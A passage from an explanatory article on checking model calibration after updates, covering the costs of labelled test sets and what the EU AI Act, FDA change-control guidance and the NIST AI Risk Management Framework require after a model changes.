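A paired test of this size might need about 310 labelled questions. At $2 a label, it costs $620 and pays for itself if a wrong answer does more than about $10 of damage. If experts must write the reference answers at $50 each, the test costs $15,500 and the break-even point rises to about $240. Reusing those answers for ten updates lowers the break-even point to about $24, as long as they stay correct and don't leak into training data. Free-form answers cost more because someone has to grade the new version's wording each time.

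These figures leave out the cost of false alarms, and an operator will rarely know how often updates do harm. The calculation still helps an operator choose between buying labels and accepting fewer answers automatically. If traffic is low, having a person review every answer for a few weeks after an update may be cheaper than a full test, and the reviews also provide labels.

A calibration check may not be enough to justify automatic decisions where a single error can seriously harm someone. Camuffo and colleagues advise against relying on model-generated labels for assessments such as hiring, performance evaluation and clinical diagnosis, where a person should be accountable. They give the same advice wherever the cost of errors exceeds the savings.

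### What the law and official guidance require after a change

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on the providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't mention calibration of confidence, so a provider could include a calibration score among its metrics or report only the share of correct answers.

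Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether the system still complies. It doesn't mention calibration either. A loss of calibration would matter legally if it caused the system to stop meeting the Act's requirements, for instance because a hiring tool automatically rejects applicants above a confidence threshold that no longer has its documented meaning.

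The Act also requires a new conformity assessment (the procedure that shows a system meets the rules) after a substantial modification. Broadly, this means a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A company that builds a high-risk system on another firm's model must have a written agreement with that firm on the information and technical access the company needs. The agreement could also require notice of new versions. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so providers have time to add calibration to their plans.

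In the United States, the closest thing to the release check described above is the Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits the device along with a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

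The testing part of the plan covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and how updates reach users, with acceptance criteria set beforehand. Calibration isn't listed separately, so the manufacturer has to include it among its performance measures. Leaving it out would be hard to defend for a device that shows doctors a probability of disease, because an update could leave sensitivity and specificity unchanged at the chosen cut-off while making every displayed probability too high.

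The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Measure 2.4 of the framework calls for monitoring a system's functionality and behaviour in production, and Manage 4.1 calls for a post-deployment monitoring plan that includes user feedback, incident response, recovery and change management. Neither entry mentions calibration, so an organization could follow both without comparing its model's confidence with its accuracy.
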